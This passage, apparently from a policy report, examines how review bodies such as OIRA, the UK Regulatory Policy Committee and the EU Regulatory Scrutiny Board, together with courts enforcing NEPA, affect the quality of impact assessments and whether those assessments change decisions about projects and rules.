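OIRA, which can hold up a significant US rule, judges both the quality of the analysis and the rule's fit with the President's policies. In *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Ellig and Fike (2013) warned that the two jobs can conflict. If OIRA's staff mainly enforce the President's wishes, their review may not improve the analysis, or may even make it worse. In September 2011, OIRA returned the Environmental Protection Agency's draft limit on ozone, a lung irritant in smog, on President Obama's instructions. In its letter, OIRA objected largely to the timing,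 because the agency was already due to reconsider the limit in 2013.

OIRA is also small. Ellig and Williams (2019) reported in *David versus Godzilla* that its staff fell from 97 in 1980 to about 53 in 2019, while the staff of the regulatory agencies grew from 115,000 to 192,000. The resulting ratio of about 3,600 regulators to each reviewer exaggerates the mismatch, because many of those regulators inspect factories or process permits and don't write rules, and since 1993 OIRA has reviewed only significant rules. But its staff have also taken on other work, such as an annual report to Congress on the benefits and costs of regulation.

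Ellig and Fike summarised earlier research on OIRA, which had mixed results. In 2003, GAO found many cases in which OIRA's review had changed an agency's analysis or its explanation of how the analysis related to the rule. But Robert Hahn found no sign that rules became more cost-effective after OIRA was created, and the economist Scott Farrow found that a rule's cost per life saved hardly affected whether OIRA rejected it. These findings could all be true if OIRA improves the documents more than the rules.

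### Which steps go with better analysis

Ellig and Fike studied which steps in making a rule were associated with better analysis. They used the Mercatus Center's scores for 71 economically significant rules that agencies proposed from 2008 to 2010, all of which required or prohibited something. This version of the scorecard had 12 criteria worth up to five points each. Four covered openness, such as whether outsiders could trace the data, four covered the quality of the analysis, and four covered its use, including plans to check the results later. The average total was 32.5 out of 60, and the highest was 48.

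Ellig and Fike then read the published documents to find out what each agency had done before it proposed the rule.

| Step before the proposal | Rules, out of 71 | Association with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Published an earlier version of the proposal | 9 | Better analysis and more claimed use of it |
| Formally asked the public for information | 11 | Better analysis and more claimed use of it |
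| Consulted state, local or tribal governments | 11 | Better analysis and more claimed use of it |
| Held a public meeting | 23 | No improvement, and possibly worse scores |
| Consulted an advisory committee it had set up | 33 | No improvement, and possibly worse scores |

Longer OIRA reviews were also associated with better analysis and more claimed use of it. Agencies claimed less use of their analysis when a temporary career official ran OIRA instead of a presidential appointee. The evaluators could assess only claimed use because they relied on what agencies wrote about their decisions.

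The result for public meetings is surprising, since a meeting should give the agency more information. Ellig and Fike suggested that interest groups may use the meeting to strike a deal. If saw makers and a safety group agree that every new saw should have a guard, and the agency intends to adopt the deal, its economists have little reason to spend months studying warning labels. Or the agency may do the same analysis but write less of it down because the main groups have already heard it. But agencies that firmly promised to hold a meeting after the proposal tended to explain more fully how they had used their analysis, perhaps because officials expected to defend it in public.

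These associations don't prove that any of the steps improve analysis. An agency that asks the public for information may not have made up its mind, and it might have done careful work anyway. Agencies may hold more meetings about rules that are especially hard to analyse. A long OIRA review can mean that the staff demanded better figures, but it can also mean that they were busy or that the White House wanted to delay the rule. The period with a temporary head fell entirely at the start of the Obama administration, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a new government. One of the groups also had only nine rules, so a few unusual cases could produce the result.

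The study also has no baseline, because the evaluators scored the published proposals and not the drafts that OIRA received.

### First and second drafts in the UK

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee publishes results for first and revised drafts. Its eight part-time members, who include economists and people from business, rate a department's assessment green if it is fit for purpose and red if it isn't. Under the rules introduced in 2023, the rating depends on the case for acting, the range of options and the reasons for choosing one of them. Before giving a red rating, the committee normally sends the department a list of the faults and lets it correct them.

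The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that, of the 122 assessments reviewed under those rules, 70% were green when they first arrived and 95% were green after review. The committee's *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*, which includes cases under the older rules, shows a similar improvement, with departments correcting 20 of the 23 submissions that had failed at first.

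Comparing two drafts of the same document gives more direct evidence than the American correlations. But the same committee rates both drafts, and a department that has a list of the faults may correct only those. The committee can't give a red rating for a poor plan to monitor the policy, for instance, and it rated 16% of the monitoring plans in the 122 assessments weak or very weak.

Departments don't seem to have learned to write better first drafts. The share of first drafts that passed was 64% in 2018–19, rose to 82% two years later, fell to 59% in 2023–24 and recovered to 70% the next year. The separate quality ratings have mostly got worse. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of government analysis has changed over time* (2025) found that the share of cost-benefit analyses rated good or satisfactory fell from 90% before April 2022 to 76% since April 2024,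 though the share for monitoring plans rose from 63% to 71%. Haste may explain some of the decline, since the government that took office in July 2024 sent the committee a large volume of legislation and wanted it quickly.

First-attempt failure rates also vary widely between departments under the same reviewer. The rate was 60% for the housing ministry, 50% for the Home Office and about 14% for the Department for Transport.

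A red rating does not stop a proposal, because ministers decide whether to go ahead. In February 2023 the committee gave a red rating to the Conservative government's assessment of a bill to impose minimum service levels during strikes. LabourList's *Watchdog says government assessment of anti-strike bill not fit for purpose* (2023) reported that Angela Rayner, then deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party, called the rating a "damning judgement". Parliament passed the bill that July.

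Labour did much the same in government. It introduced its Employment Rights Bill, which Rayner championed, in October 2024, before the Regulatory Policy Committee had received the assessment. The committee's opinion, *Employment Rights Bill* (2024), came out in late November and found eight of the 23 individual assessments unfit for purpose. Parliament passed this bill too. In January 2026, after the bill had become law, the business department published an updated assessment that tried to answer the criticisms. The committee did not review the new version, and the rules did not require it to.

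An assessment can also arrive too late for a review to affect the decision. Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in one day in April 2025, and the committee did not finish reviewing the assessment until December. The committee publishes a statement when a bill or other measure reaches Parliament without a required assessment and opinion. It named 11 such cases in 2024–25, nine of them bills.

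The committee's 15 staff are civil servants in the business department, which is an obvious threat to its independence, but the committee still gave that department's Employment Rights assessment a failing rating. Lateness has been a more visible problem than any lack of independence.

### The EU's near-veto

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which is made up of European Commission officials and outside experts, has more power. If the board gives a negative opinion on a Commission department's impact assessment, the department must revise and resubmit the assessment before the proposal can proceed, according to the Commission. After a second negative opinion, only a vice-president can take the proposal to the full group of commissioners, who may still adopt it.

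The Regulatory Scrutiny Board uses this power often. It rejected about four in ten first drafts in 2016 and 2017. More recently, it gave a negative opinion on a draft assessment for a planned telecoms law (*Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act*). An assessment of changes to the disclosure rules for sustainable investments needed a second opinion, which was "positive with reservations" (*Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*). A positive second opinion is evidence that the board was more satisfied, but, as in the UK, the reviewer is judging revisions made in response to its own criticisms.

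The European Parliamentary Research Service provides a partly independent check. Its *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* concluded that closer early scrutiny by the board appeared to have improved the final assessments. The researchers could not confirm this because they had no comparable group of unreviewed assessments.

The board's main weakness is that it has nothing to reject when the Commission makes a proposal without an assessment. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, quoted the parliamentary researchers' finding that only 18 of 80 legislative proposals since December 2024 came with an impact assessment. Of the other 62, 25 had or were due to have a less formal analysis. Some of the 62 may have been too minor to need more, but they also included urgent proposals to cut back existing regulation. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates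 complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had not properly justified the urgency in three related cases. The Commission admitted failures of transparency but did not withdraw the proposals.

The European Commission changed the system in April 2026. Under *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the board still gives verdicts on major proposals, but only recommendations on urgent ones and on "targeted" changes to existing laws. In the most urgent cases, a commissioner can waive the usual steps, and the Commission then has up to three months after adopting the proposal to publish an analysis. The Commission argues that the board will see a wider range of proposals. That would be a gain if many of the 62 would otherwise have had no review.

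The law professor Alberto Alemanno objected, in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), that the Commission decides which proposals are urgent or targeted, and that the board can't question its choice. The triggers in NEPA and the New York hiring law have the same problem. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation*, an opinion on a package of tax changes, suggests how the lighter review may look. The board asked for "substantial improvements" but marked its overall opinion "Not qualified", which apparently means that it gave no verdict. Under the old system, a draft with such faults might well have failed.

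### Outside experts in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent foundation, has reviewed environmental statements since 1987. It assembles a panel of outside specialists for each case, so a statement on a dam could go to a fish biologist and a hydrologist. The commission publishes its advice but can't block a project. If a statement lacks important information, the commission often tells the authority before giving its final advice, so the authority can add it. If the authority ignores the advice, the project's opponents can use that as an argument in court.

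Even specialists miss errors. The commission accepted the 2014 environmental statement for expanding Lelystad Airport, east of Amsterdam, but three years later local residents found mistakes in the noise calculations, and the government had to redo them. The residents had more reason than any panel to check the figures for their own villages.

### Living wills for banks

US bank regulators can punish a bank that doesn't fix a bad assessment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, requires large banks to write "living wills", which are plans for going through bankruptcy without damaging the wider financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. If both agencies find a plan not credible, the bank must correct it. If it fails to, they can restrict its growth or require it to hold more capital, and they can eventually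 order it to sell parts of its business.

In August 2014 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve criticised the plans of 11 big banks for unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis. The FDIC declared the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not. Because the two agencies did not agree, the banks faced no sanctions.

In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They sent each bank a letter listing the faults in its plan and gave it until 1 October to correct them. In their letter to JPMorgan, they criticised how the bank estimated the cash its subsidiaries would need in a bankruptcy. JPMorgan set up a holding company to keep money ready for them. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon changed their strategies so that only the parent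 company would enter bankruptcy, while the subsidiaries kept operating.

The agencies accepted four of the revised plans in December 2016. They rejected Wells Fargo's again and barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying companies other than banks. Wells Fargo corrected the remaining faults, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

These banks changed their organisation as well as their documents, a kind of change the UK figures cannot show. The sequence suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered, although new capital rules were pushing banks in the same direction at the time. This does not show that the plans would work. Swiss authorities had a plan ready for restructuring Credit Suisse, one of the 11 banks from 2014, but when it nearly collapsed in March 2023 they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead.

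### A privacy office inside the department

Reviewers inside an organisation can see a project much earlier than outsiders can, but they have to work with the people they criticise. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Both had to follow the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires agencies to assess privacy effects before they adopt technology that handles personal information.

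The State Department proposed passports with chips that would store the traveller's details unencrypted. Critics warned that a stranger with a suitable device could read the details from a distance. Nearly all of the more than 2,300 public comments were hostile, and the department then added shielding to the cover and a lock that opens only when a border officer scans the printed page. The department's privacy assessment should have prompted these changes, but it had done little to raise the problem.

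The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. Its designers stored only a serial number on each chip and kept personal details in a separate database, so a stranger who read the chip would not learn the visitor's name. The department also published more thorough privacy assessments and consulted outside critics.

Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to the department's privacy office. Congress had required the department to appoint a senior privacy officer, who reported directly to its head and sent Congress an annual report. The officer had specialist staff who understood the law and the technology and worked with project teams while the design could still change. A committee of outside experts also supported the office. The State Department had the same duty to write assessments but no comparable office.

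Comparing two departments can't isolate the effect of the office. Homeland Security was new and controversial, and Congress and campaigners were watching it closely, so it might have taken more care even without the office. The State Department also had to follow international passport standards. The office didn't always prevail, either. When a cheaper passport card was planned later, Homeland Security favoured a chip that border officers could read from several metres away, despite objections from privacy advocates. The study is good evidence of how an internal reviewer can change a design, but weaker evidence of how often that happens.

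### What the effective reviewers had in common

Where drafts clearly improved, the reviewers had named particular faults and the organisation had to respond before it got something it wanted, such as a bank avoiding restrictions or a Commission department moving its proposal forward. British departments mostly revised their drafts to avoid a public red rating, so a formal veto isn't always necessary. But a bad rating did not delay a bill that ministers were determined to pass.

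The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) found only 41% of impact assessments acceptable. The council hopes to improve on this by gaining some of the UK reviewer's advantages: it is trying to see drafts earlier and asking to see deficient ones again. Its standards may differ from those in the UK, so the gap between its 41% and the UK's 95% doesn't measure the effect of a second review.

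Expertise and early access helped reviewers in both the privacy case and the Dutch system. There is less evidence on whether staff numbers and formal independence matter. The UK committee gets most failing assessments corrected with 15 staff employed by a government department, though it handles fewer than 100 cases a year. OIRA has a larger staff but reviews far more rules, and the average analysis that passed its review in the Mercatus sample earned only about half the available points.

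There is fairly strong evidence, from several countries and from drafts written before and after review, that reviewers with some power to withhold approval improve assessments. Evidence that they also improve decisions is much weaker. None of these studies assigned reviewers at random, and most measured the assessment instead of what happened to the project. Neither the UK committee nor the EU board can insist on seeing a draft before an urgent proposal goes ahead, so governments can still avoid review when they are most likely to make hurried mistakes.

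## What courts add, and what litigation costs

OIRA and the British committee can review only the analyses that departments send them. A court can also hear a complaint that an agency never wrote an assessment, as long as somebody sues. An agency in a hurry can't block such lawsuits, but Congress can. In 2023 it exempted the Mountain Valley gas pipeline from court challenges under NEPA and other environmental laws. But judges usually hear a case after the agency has made its decision, and they are rarely experts in the subject being assessed.

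### How NEPA became enforceable

Congress did not plan for judges to enforce NEPA. The act doesn't mention lawsuits, and *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that nobody raised judicial review of environmental statements when Congress debated the act. People who sue over a NEPA review rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets them challenge final decisions by federal agencies. Some agencies took the duty to write these statements lightly at first. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, most of them under 15 pages.

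NEPA might have been ignored, as the House's forecasting rule was, if the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had not decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* that July. The commission was licensing a nuclear power station on Chesapeake Bay, and its rules allowed paper compliance. They required an environmental statement to accompany each application, but the hearing board could ignore the statement unless someone raised an environmental objection. The court rejected the rules, holding that agencies must follow NEPA's procedures "to the fullest extent possible" and that Congress had not meant the act to be a "paper tiger".

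Earlier that year, a federal judge in Arkansas had halted work on the Gillham Dam because the Army Corps of Engineers had not studied the alternatives properly. The Corps wrote a fuller statement, the courts accepted it, and the Corps finished the dam.

Under the test they developed, courts ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental effects of its plan and considered reasonable alternatives. Judges do not redo the science. For the irrigation dam, the judge would ask whether the agency studied the salmon, relied on reasonable information, answered serious criticism and explained its conclusion. If the agency's biologists predict a 10% loss of salmon and the fishing association's biologists predict 30%, the agency will probably win if it explains why it trusts the lower figure. It is much more likely to lose if the statement never mentions salmon.

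The Supreme Court set the limits of this review in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer in a national forest in Washington State. An appeals court had required a complete plan for reducing the harm. The justices unanimously disagreed, because NEPA "does not mandate particular results". They added that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd, if it had considered that loss first.

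### The Supreme Court asks for deference

*Robertson* limited what courts could demand of agencies but left open how closely judges should review an impact statement. Two law professors, Blumm and Brown, wrote in 1990 that NEPA's wording allowed "the hardest of looks or the softest of glances". In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved it after preparing an environmental impact statement (EIS). Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued. The appeals court in Washington agreed that the board should have done more to study the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according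 to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

The Court held that an agency does not have to study the effects of other projects separate in time or place from its own. It also held that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on what to include in a statement and in how much detail. The law firm Fredrikson quotes the Court's instruction not to "micromanage" choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Three justices agreed with the result but not all the reasoning. They thought it was enough that the board had no power to reject a railway because of harm that oil companies might do elsewhere.

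After this ruling, the agency that licenses the irrigation dam would probably not have to study a fertiliser factory that someone might later build to serve the newly irrigated farms, but it would still have to study the salmon. Even so, a mistake about the salmon might not stop the dam. The lawyer Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expected more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error, and the law of December 2026 has since made that more likely.

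Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, doubted that sweeping deference had long been a "bedrock principle" of this area of law.

Agencies have done well in court since *Seven County*. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts the year's rulings by federal appeals courts. Agencies won 11 of the 12 rulings after *Seven County* outright and partly won the other. The paper's totals for the whole year imply that agencies won only 11 of the 19 earlier rulings outright. Some of the improvement is due to the federal energy regulator, which won all eight of its cases in 2025 and accounts for a third of the later rulings but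 only about a fifth of the earlier ones. Other agencies did better too. But 12 rulings is a small sample, and agencies had won 86% of appeals in 2012, long before the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*.

The one partial defeat was over Willow, an oil project in Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management compared alternatives assuming that the company would fully develop its leases, then approved a version that departed from this assumption. The court found that the bureau had not adequately explained the departure, but left the approval in place. In January 2025, before *Seven County*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was tougher on a rule that let railways carry liquefied natural gas. It held that the regulator had not adequately considered public safety when it decided not to prepare an EIS.

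O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues report in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) that judges have also extended the new deference to the shorter environmental assessments. Opponents are still suing, but Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) found that by March 2026 lower courts had cancelled only three agency actions since the *Seven County* ruling.

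### How often people sue, and who wins

Lawsuits challenge few NEPA decisions overall, but they are common among large transport and energy projects that require an EIS. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) uses government surveys that recorded 1,499 lawsuits from 2001 to 2013, about 115 a year. It estimates that agencies made roughly 51,000 NEPA decisions a year, so about one in 450 was challenged in court. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects with EISs completed between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 100 of them (28%) in court before construction.

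| What the researchers counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits per NEPA decision of any kind (Ruple and Race) | 2001–2013 | About 0.2% |
| Final EISs whose adequacy a court ruled on (Ruple and Race) | 2001–2013 | 16.1% |
| Final EISs that a court found inadequate (Ruple and Race) | 2005–2013 | 6.9% |
| EISs that opponents challenged (Adelman and Glicksman) | 2001–2015 | 20% |
| Large projects with an EIS that opponents sued over (Bennon and Wilson) | EISs from 2010–2018 | 28% |

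These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose that agencies make 10,000 decisions, of which 100 need a full EIS, and that opponents sue over 25 of those 100 and none of the rest. The rate is 25% for projects with an EIS but only 0.25%, or one in 400, for all decisions. Nearly all of the 10,000 are decisions that nobody would sue over, such as those about snow fences and personnel. Ruple and Race relied on the rule of thumb that EISs are 1% of reviews, which probably undercounts exclusions, so the true rate may be lower than one in 450.

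The 28% also includes projects challenged only under laws other than NEPA, which make up 11 of the 100 litigated projects. Without them, the rate is 25%. The rate per project is still more useful to someone planning a pipeline, while the rate per decision is better for judging the burden on the government as a whole. Neither rate helps a solar developer much, because opponents sued over 14 of the 22 solar projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample, compared with about a quarter of the new highways. NEPA gives people a way to object to harm near their homes, and a court that hears their case doesn't weigh that harm against the project's climate benefits.

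The government usually wins. Ruple and Race counted 63% of outcomes as government wins and 19% as losses, and most of the rest were settlements. The wins include cases that judges dismissed on procedural grounds or that plaintiffs withdrew. Between 2005 and 2013, agencies won only 58% of the time when a judge ruled on whether an environmental impact statement was adequate.

Environmental groups file about 70% of the cases. According to the published version of Adelman and Glicksman's study, they win 35% of their cases in the lower federal courts, against 16% for other plaintiffs. The researchers took this as evidence that the groups choose cases on their merits and don't sue merely to cause delay. That is plausible, but a group can cause delay without winning. Half of NEPA lawsuits take more than 23 months, and a developer's loan or contract may not last that long.

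Whether plaintiffs win also depends partly on which judges hear the case and which administration defends it. Plaintiffs were about twice as likely to win in the lower courts under President George W. Bush as under President Obama, and judges appointed by Democrats sided with them more often. The Bush administration may have written worse assessments, but judges' politics seem to matter too. Officials can't reliably tell from the hard-look test whether a statement is good enough, so the safest response is to add more pages.

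### Longer statements and slower decisions

From 2013 to 2018, the average final environmental impact statement was 661 pages long, with another 1,042 pages of appendices. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations had set a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, but a senior official could waive these limits.

Bennon and Wilson attribute the growth to how courts apply the hard-look test. Judges defer to an agency's findings on subjects it studied but are much less forgiving about subjects it left out. Opponents therefore look for an effect or alternative missing from the draft, and the agency tries to cover everything first. Officials call this "litigation-proofing". An early study of the Army Corps of Engineers found that the Corps put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. In a 2010 survey, Forest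 Service officials often ranked a project's likely environmental impact below the risk of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention when deciding whether it needed an EIS. This finding should worry supporters of judicial review most, because the threat of a lawsuit can steer analysis towards projects with determined opponents and away from those that do the most damage.

The reviews are also slow. The 1,161 EISs in a government database for 2010 to 2017 took an average of 4.5 years from the first public notice to the final decision. The median was lower, at 3.6 years, because a few very long reviews raised the average. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than six.

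The main dispute is how much of that time is due to litigation. Both sides rely on the same pattern, in which agencies that write their statements quickly tend to face more lawsuits. The Forest Service takes a median of 2.9 years, and its share of EIS lawsuits is 1.4 times its share of EISs. The Federal Highway Administration takes 6.9 years, and its ratio is 0.3. Ruple and Race suspected that hasty work invites lawsuits, so deadlines could lead to more of them. Bennon and Wilson found a similar pattern across industries, with solar projects spending an average of 2.4 years in review and new highways 9.6 years. But they thought fear of lawsuits was slowing the reviews. A private solar company loses money while it waits, so it accepts the risk of a lawsuit and moves on, whereas a highway department spends public money and can afford to keep revising.

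Both explanations could be partly right, and the data can't separate them. Ruple and Race had only eight agencies or groups of agencies to compare, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The Fish and Wildlife Service doesn't fit the pattern, since it is slower than the median and has the highest rate of lawsuits of the eight. Solar farms and highways also differ in much more than how the people responsible for them view lawsuits.

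Lawsuits are not the only cause of delay. Around the year 2000, the Federal Highway Administration asked its offices why some statements took so long. The most common answer was a lack of funding, followed by low priority, local controversy and complexity. Of Bennon and Wilson's 355 projects, about 16% were still in planning in autumn 2022, at least four years after the final EIS, and 14% had been cancelled. Projects that faced lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled. But the lawsuits may not have caused the cancellations, because a project with weak finances or little political support may attract opponents and fail for the same reasons.

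The hardest cost to measure falls on projects that nobody sues over. Planners of Boston's "Big Dig", a huge project to put a highway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset its effects, partly to keep opponents out of court. Those agreements made up half the project's cost, though some of that money bought real improvements for neighbours and so was not wasted. Bennon and Wilson concluded that nobody can readily tabulate all of NEPA's costs and benefits, but that the debate about reform had paid too little attention to the courts.

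Congress mostly changed the rules for the documents. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 wrote the old limits of 150 and 300 pages for an EIS into the statute and limited environmental assessments to 75 pages. Agencies have two years to finish an EIS and one year to finish an assessment, but can extend both deadlines. A company can go to court if the agency misses one. Roughly three-quarters of the EISs from 2010 to 2017 took longer than two years, so meeting the deadline requires a big change.

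The page limits are easier to avoid, because they exclude appendices, which were already longer than the statements themselves. They also left agencies with a reason to write long statements, since an agency that cut a chapter to save space could still lose in court for leaving it out. *Seven County* addresses that problem more directly, because an agency that expects courts to defer to it has less need to cover everything. It is unclear whether agencies will trust the ruling enough to write less. Goldberg (2026), in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, reported that the ruling's effect on new projects was still untested because businesses were cautious about investing.

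### Two before-and-after comparisons

NEPA has been enforceable in court for almost as long as it has existed, so its record can't show what a duty to anticipate would achieve without courts. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 provides better evidence. It requires agencies to analyse how a proposed rule will affect small businesses, small local governments and similar bodies, unless they certify that the rule will not have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number" of them. Nobody could sue an agency simply for breaking this duty until Congress allowed such lawsuits in 1996.

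In 2000, GAO found that four offices of the Environmental Protection Agency had analyzed a smaller share of their rules after the 1996 change exposed agencies to lawsuits. The offices certified 78% of their substantive proposed rules in the two and a half years before the change and 96% in the two and a half years after it, so the share that got an analysis fell from 22% to 4%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the threat of a lawsuit made agencies do more analysis.

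Courts were probably not the main reason. The 1996 law also made the agency convene a panel to consult small businesses about every proposed rule that it did not certify. Officials told GAO that they had previously written an analysis for any rule with any effect on small organisations, but that the panels made this too expensive, so they raised their threshold. GAO's figures also don't measure quality, so the few analyses that remained may have been better than the old ones. The agency also now had to give a factual basis for each certification, which judges could check.

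Judges used their new power. In 1998 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the government had not properly analysed how a deep cut in shark-fishing quotas would affect small fishing businesses, and ordered it to redo the analysis. The next year the same judge found that the new analysis did not comply either.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded better to a defeat in court. By law, it must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that would have made it easier for large shareholders to nominate company directors. The judges said the SEC had neither quantified some costs nor explained why it couldn't, and had not supported some of its predictions. In March 2012 the SEC's staff issued new guidance that brought economists into rule-writing from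 the start.

Jerry Ellig, who analysed the Mercatus Report Card results, later used similar criteria to score SEC analyses from before and after the guidance. The later analyses were clearly better in most respects, although large gaps remained. This is the best evidence that a court can improve the quality of analysis, but the ruling wasn't the only cause. Members of Congress and the SEC's inspector general were also criticising the agency's economic work, and the SEC was hiring more economists. The SEC had already lost cases over its economic analysis in 2005 and 2010 without fixing the problem, so one defeat isn't always enough. Even after these improvements, another appeals court rejected an SEC rule on share buybacks in 2023, partly because the SEC had not properly shown the rule's benefits.

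A higher score also doesn't mean the numbers are right. The law professor John Coates argued in 2014 that nobody could yet reliably quantify the costs and benefits of most major financial rules. If he is right, a court that insists on figures may get guesses that look like reliable estimates.

The two agencies may have responded differently because only one could easily avoid the duty. The SEC lost an entire rule and could not exempt itself, so it had to improve its analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency could certify that no analysis was necessary. Agencies can avoid a full analysis under NEPA in similar ways, by using categorical exclusions or promising to reduce the harm.

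When agencies can't avoid an assessment, the threat of a lawsuit reliably makes them produce a document, and usually a fuller record of alternatives, objections and replies. It gives them much less reason to forecast well, because a judge examines the record as it stood when the agency decided. If an agency predicted that a dam would kill 10% of the salmon and explained its reasoning, it wins, even if half the salmon later die. An agency that correctly predicted the loss of half the salmon but forgot to discuss a lower dam may have to start again.

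## Whether assessments change decisions, and whether anyone checks afterwards

By the time an agency publishes its environmental statement on a dam, it may have spent years on the plans and promised the water to farmers. Under *Robertson*, it can then approve the dam regardless of the predictions in its statement. The forecast will probably affect the decision only if officials receive it while they can still change the plans and have a workable alternative to compare. Forecasts for later dams will improve only if somebody checks earlier forecasts against what happened, for example by counting the fish after a dam is built.

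### Timing and alternatives

NEPA reviews often start too late. The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) draws on interviews with people who had long experience of the process, including critics. They reported that agencies sometimes consulted the public and other agencies only after effectively making a decision. Some agencies treated the environmental impact statement as an end in itself. The Council oversees NEPA and called it a success overall, so it had little reason to exaggerate these faults.

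Early reviews have a different problem, because the project may change afterwards. Teena Reichgott, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), noted in *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts* (2006) that agencies typically reviewed transport projects when only about 30% of the design was complete, and had no reliable way to tell when a project had changed too much for the forecast to apply. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, cite British research that found that in half of cases the design changed after the assessment was published, which could make the promised mitigation obsolete. They blame much of the weak influence of assessments on producing a single stand-alone report while the design work continues separately.

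Some evidence suggests that agencies make less damaging decisions when they compare more alternatives. *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) examined 16 environmental impact statements on oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. The expected environmental damage fell substantially between the draft and final statements, but only slightly between the final statement and the decision. It fell more where the agency had considered a broader range of alternatives. That may be because officials had better options to choose from, but agencies may also study more alternatives when a project has more room for improvement. Ruple and Capone accepted that other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, might explain part of the reduction, but not all of it. The study compared forecasts rather than measured damage, so the actual damage may have fallen by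 less.

A much larger study, covering several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas, found the opposite, that NEPA had little effect on agencies' decisions. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the findings may differ because Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, while the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also approves the project. An assessment may have more influence when the people who write it can also change the plan. But two studies can't settle this, and Emerson and colleagues found very few others on the performance of American assessments. Most research relies on experts' opinions or on a dozen or two statements at most.

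### Altered projects and abandoned ones

European researchers have more often asked planners and developers what changed. Several British studies found that developers modified between half and two-thirds of projects, either before or after they submitted the assessment. A Dutch study of 100 projects found that assessment affected the design of 52% of them.

Most of these changes were modest. In one of the British studies, which covered 40 planning decisions, 35% of planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. But only one officer thought the decision would have gone the other way without it, while 47% said it made no difference to the decision and 50% said the decision would have been the same but the assessment had other benefits, such as information for setting permit conditions. Cashmore and colleagues concluded that assessments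 mostly led to "fine tuning" and seldom to fundamental changes, such as a new location.

Better environmental impact assessments don't necessarily lead to more changes in projects. *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (Barker and Wood, 1999) found that the share of satisfactory assessments in its samples rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96, but it found no apparent trend in the number or significance of the changes developers made to their projects.

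How much influence researchers find also depends on where they look. Dutch researchers judged the same ten assessments in three ways. They counted two as effective based on the project documents, four when they also reconstructed how each decision was made, and six when they went by the participants' own views. Documents probably miss some informal influence, but participants exaggerate. Cashmore and colleagues point out that British officials who claimed an assessment had influenced them often did not reflect this in their summary reports.

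None of these surveys can count projects that developers dropped before writing an assessment. A company that expects a forecast of serious harm from a dam may choose another site or not propose the dam at all. Cashmore and colleagues thought there was evidence of this deterrent effect but that it would be extremely hard to measure. The law professor Michael Gerrard also argued, in a 2009 article on NEPA's effect outside the courtroom, that court cases are a poor guide to how the law changes projects.

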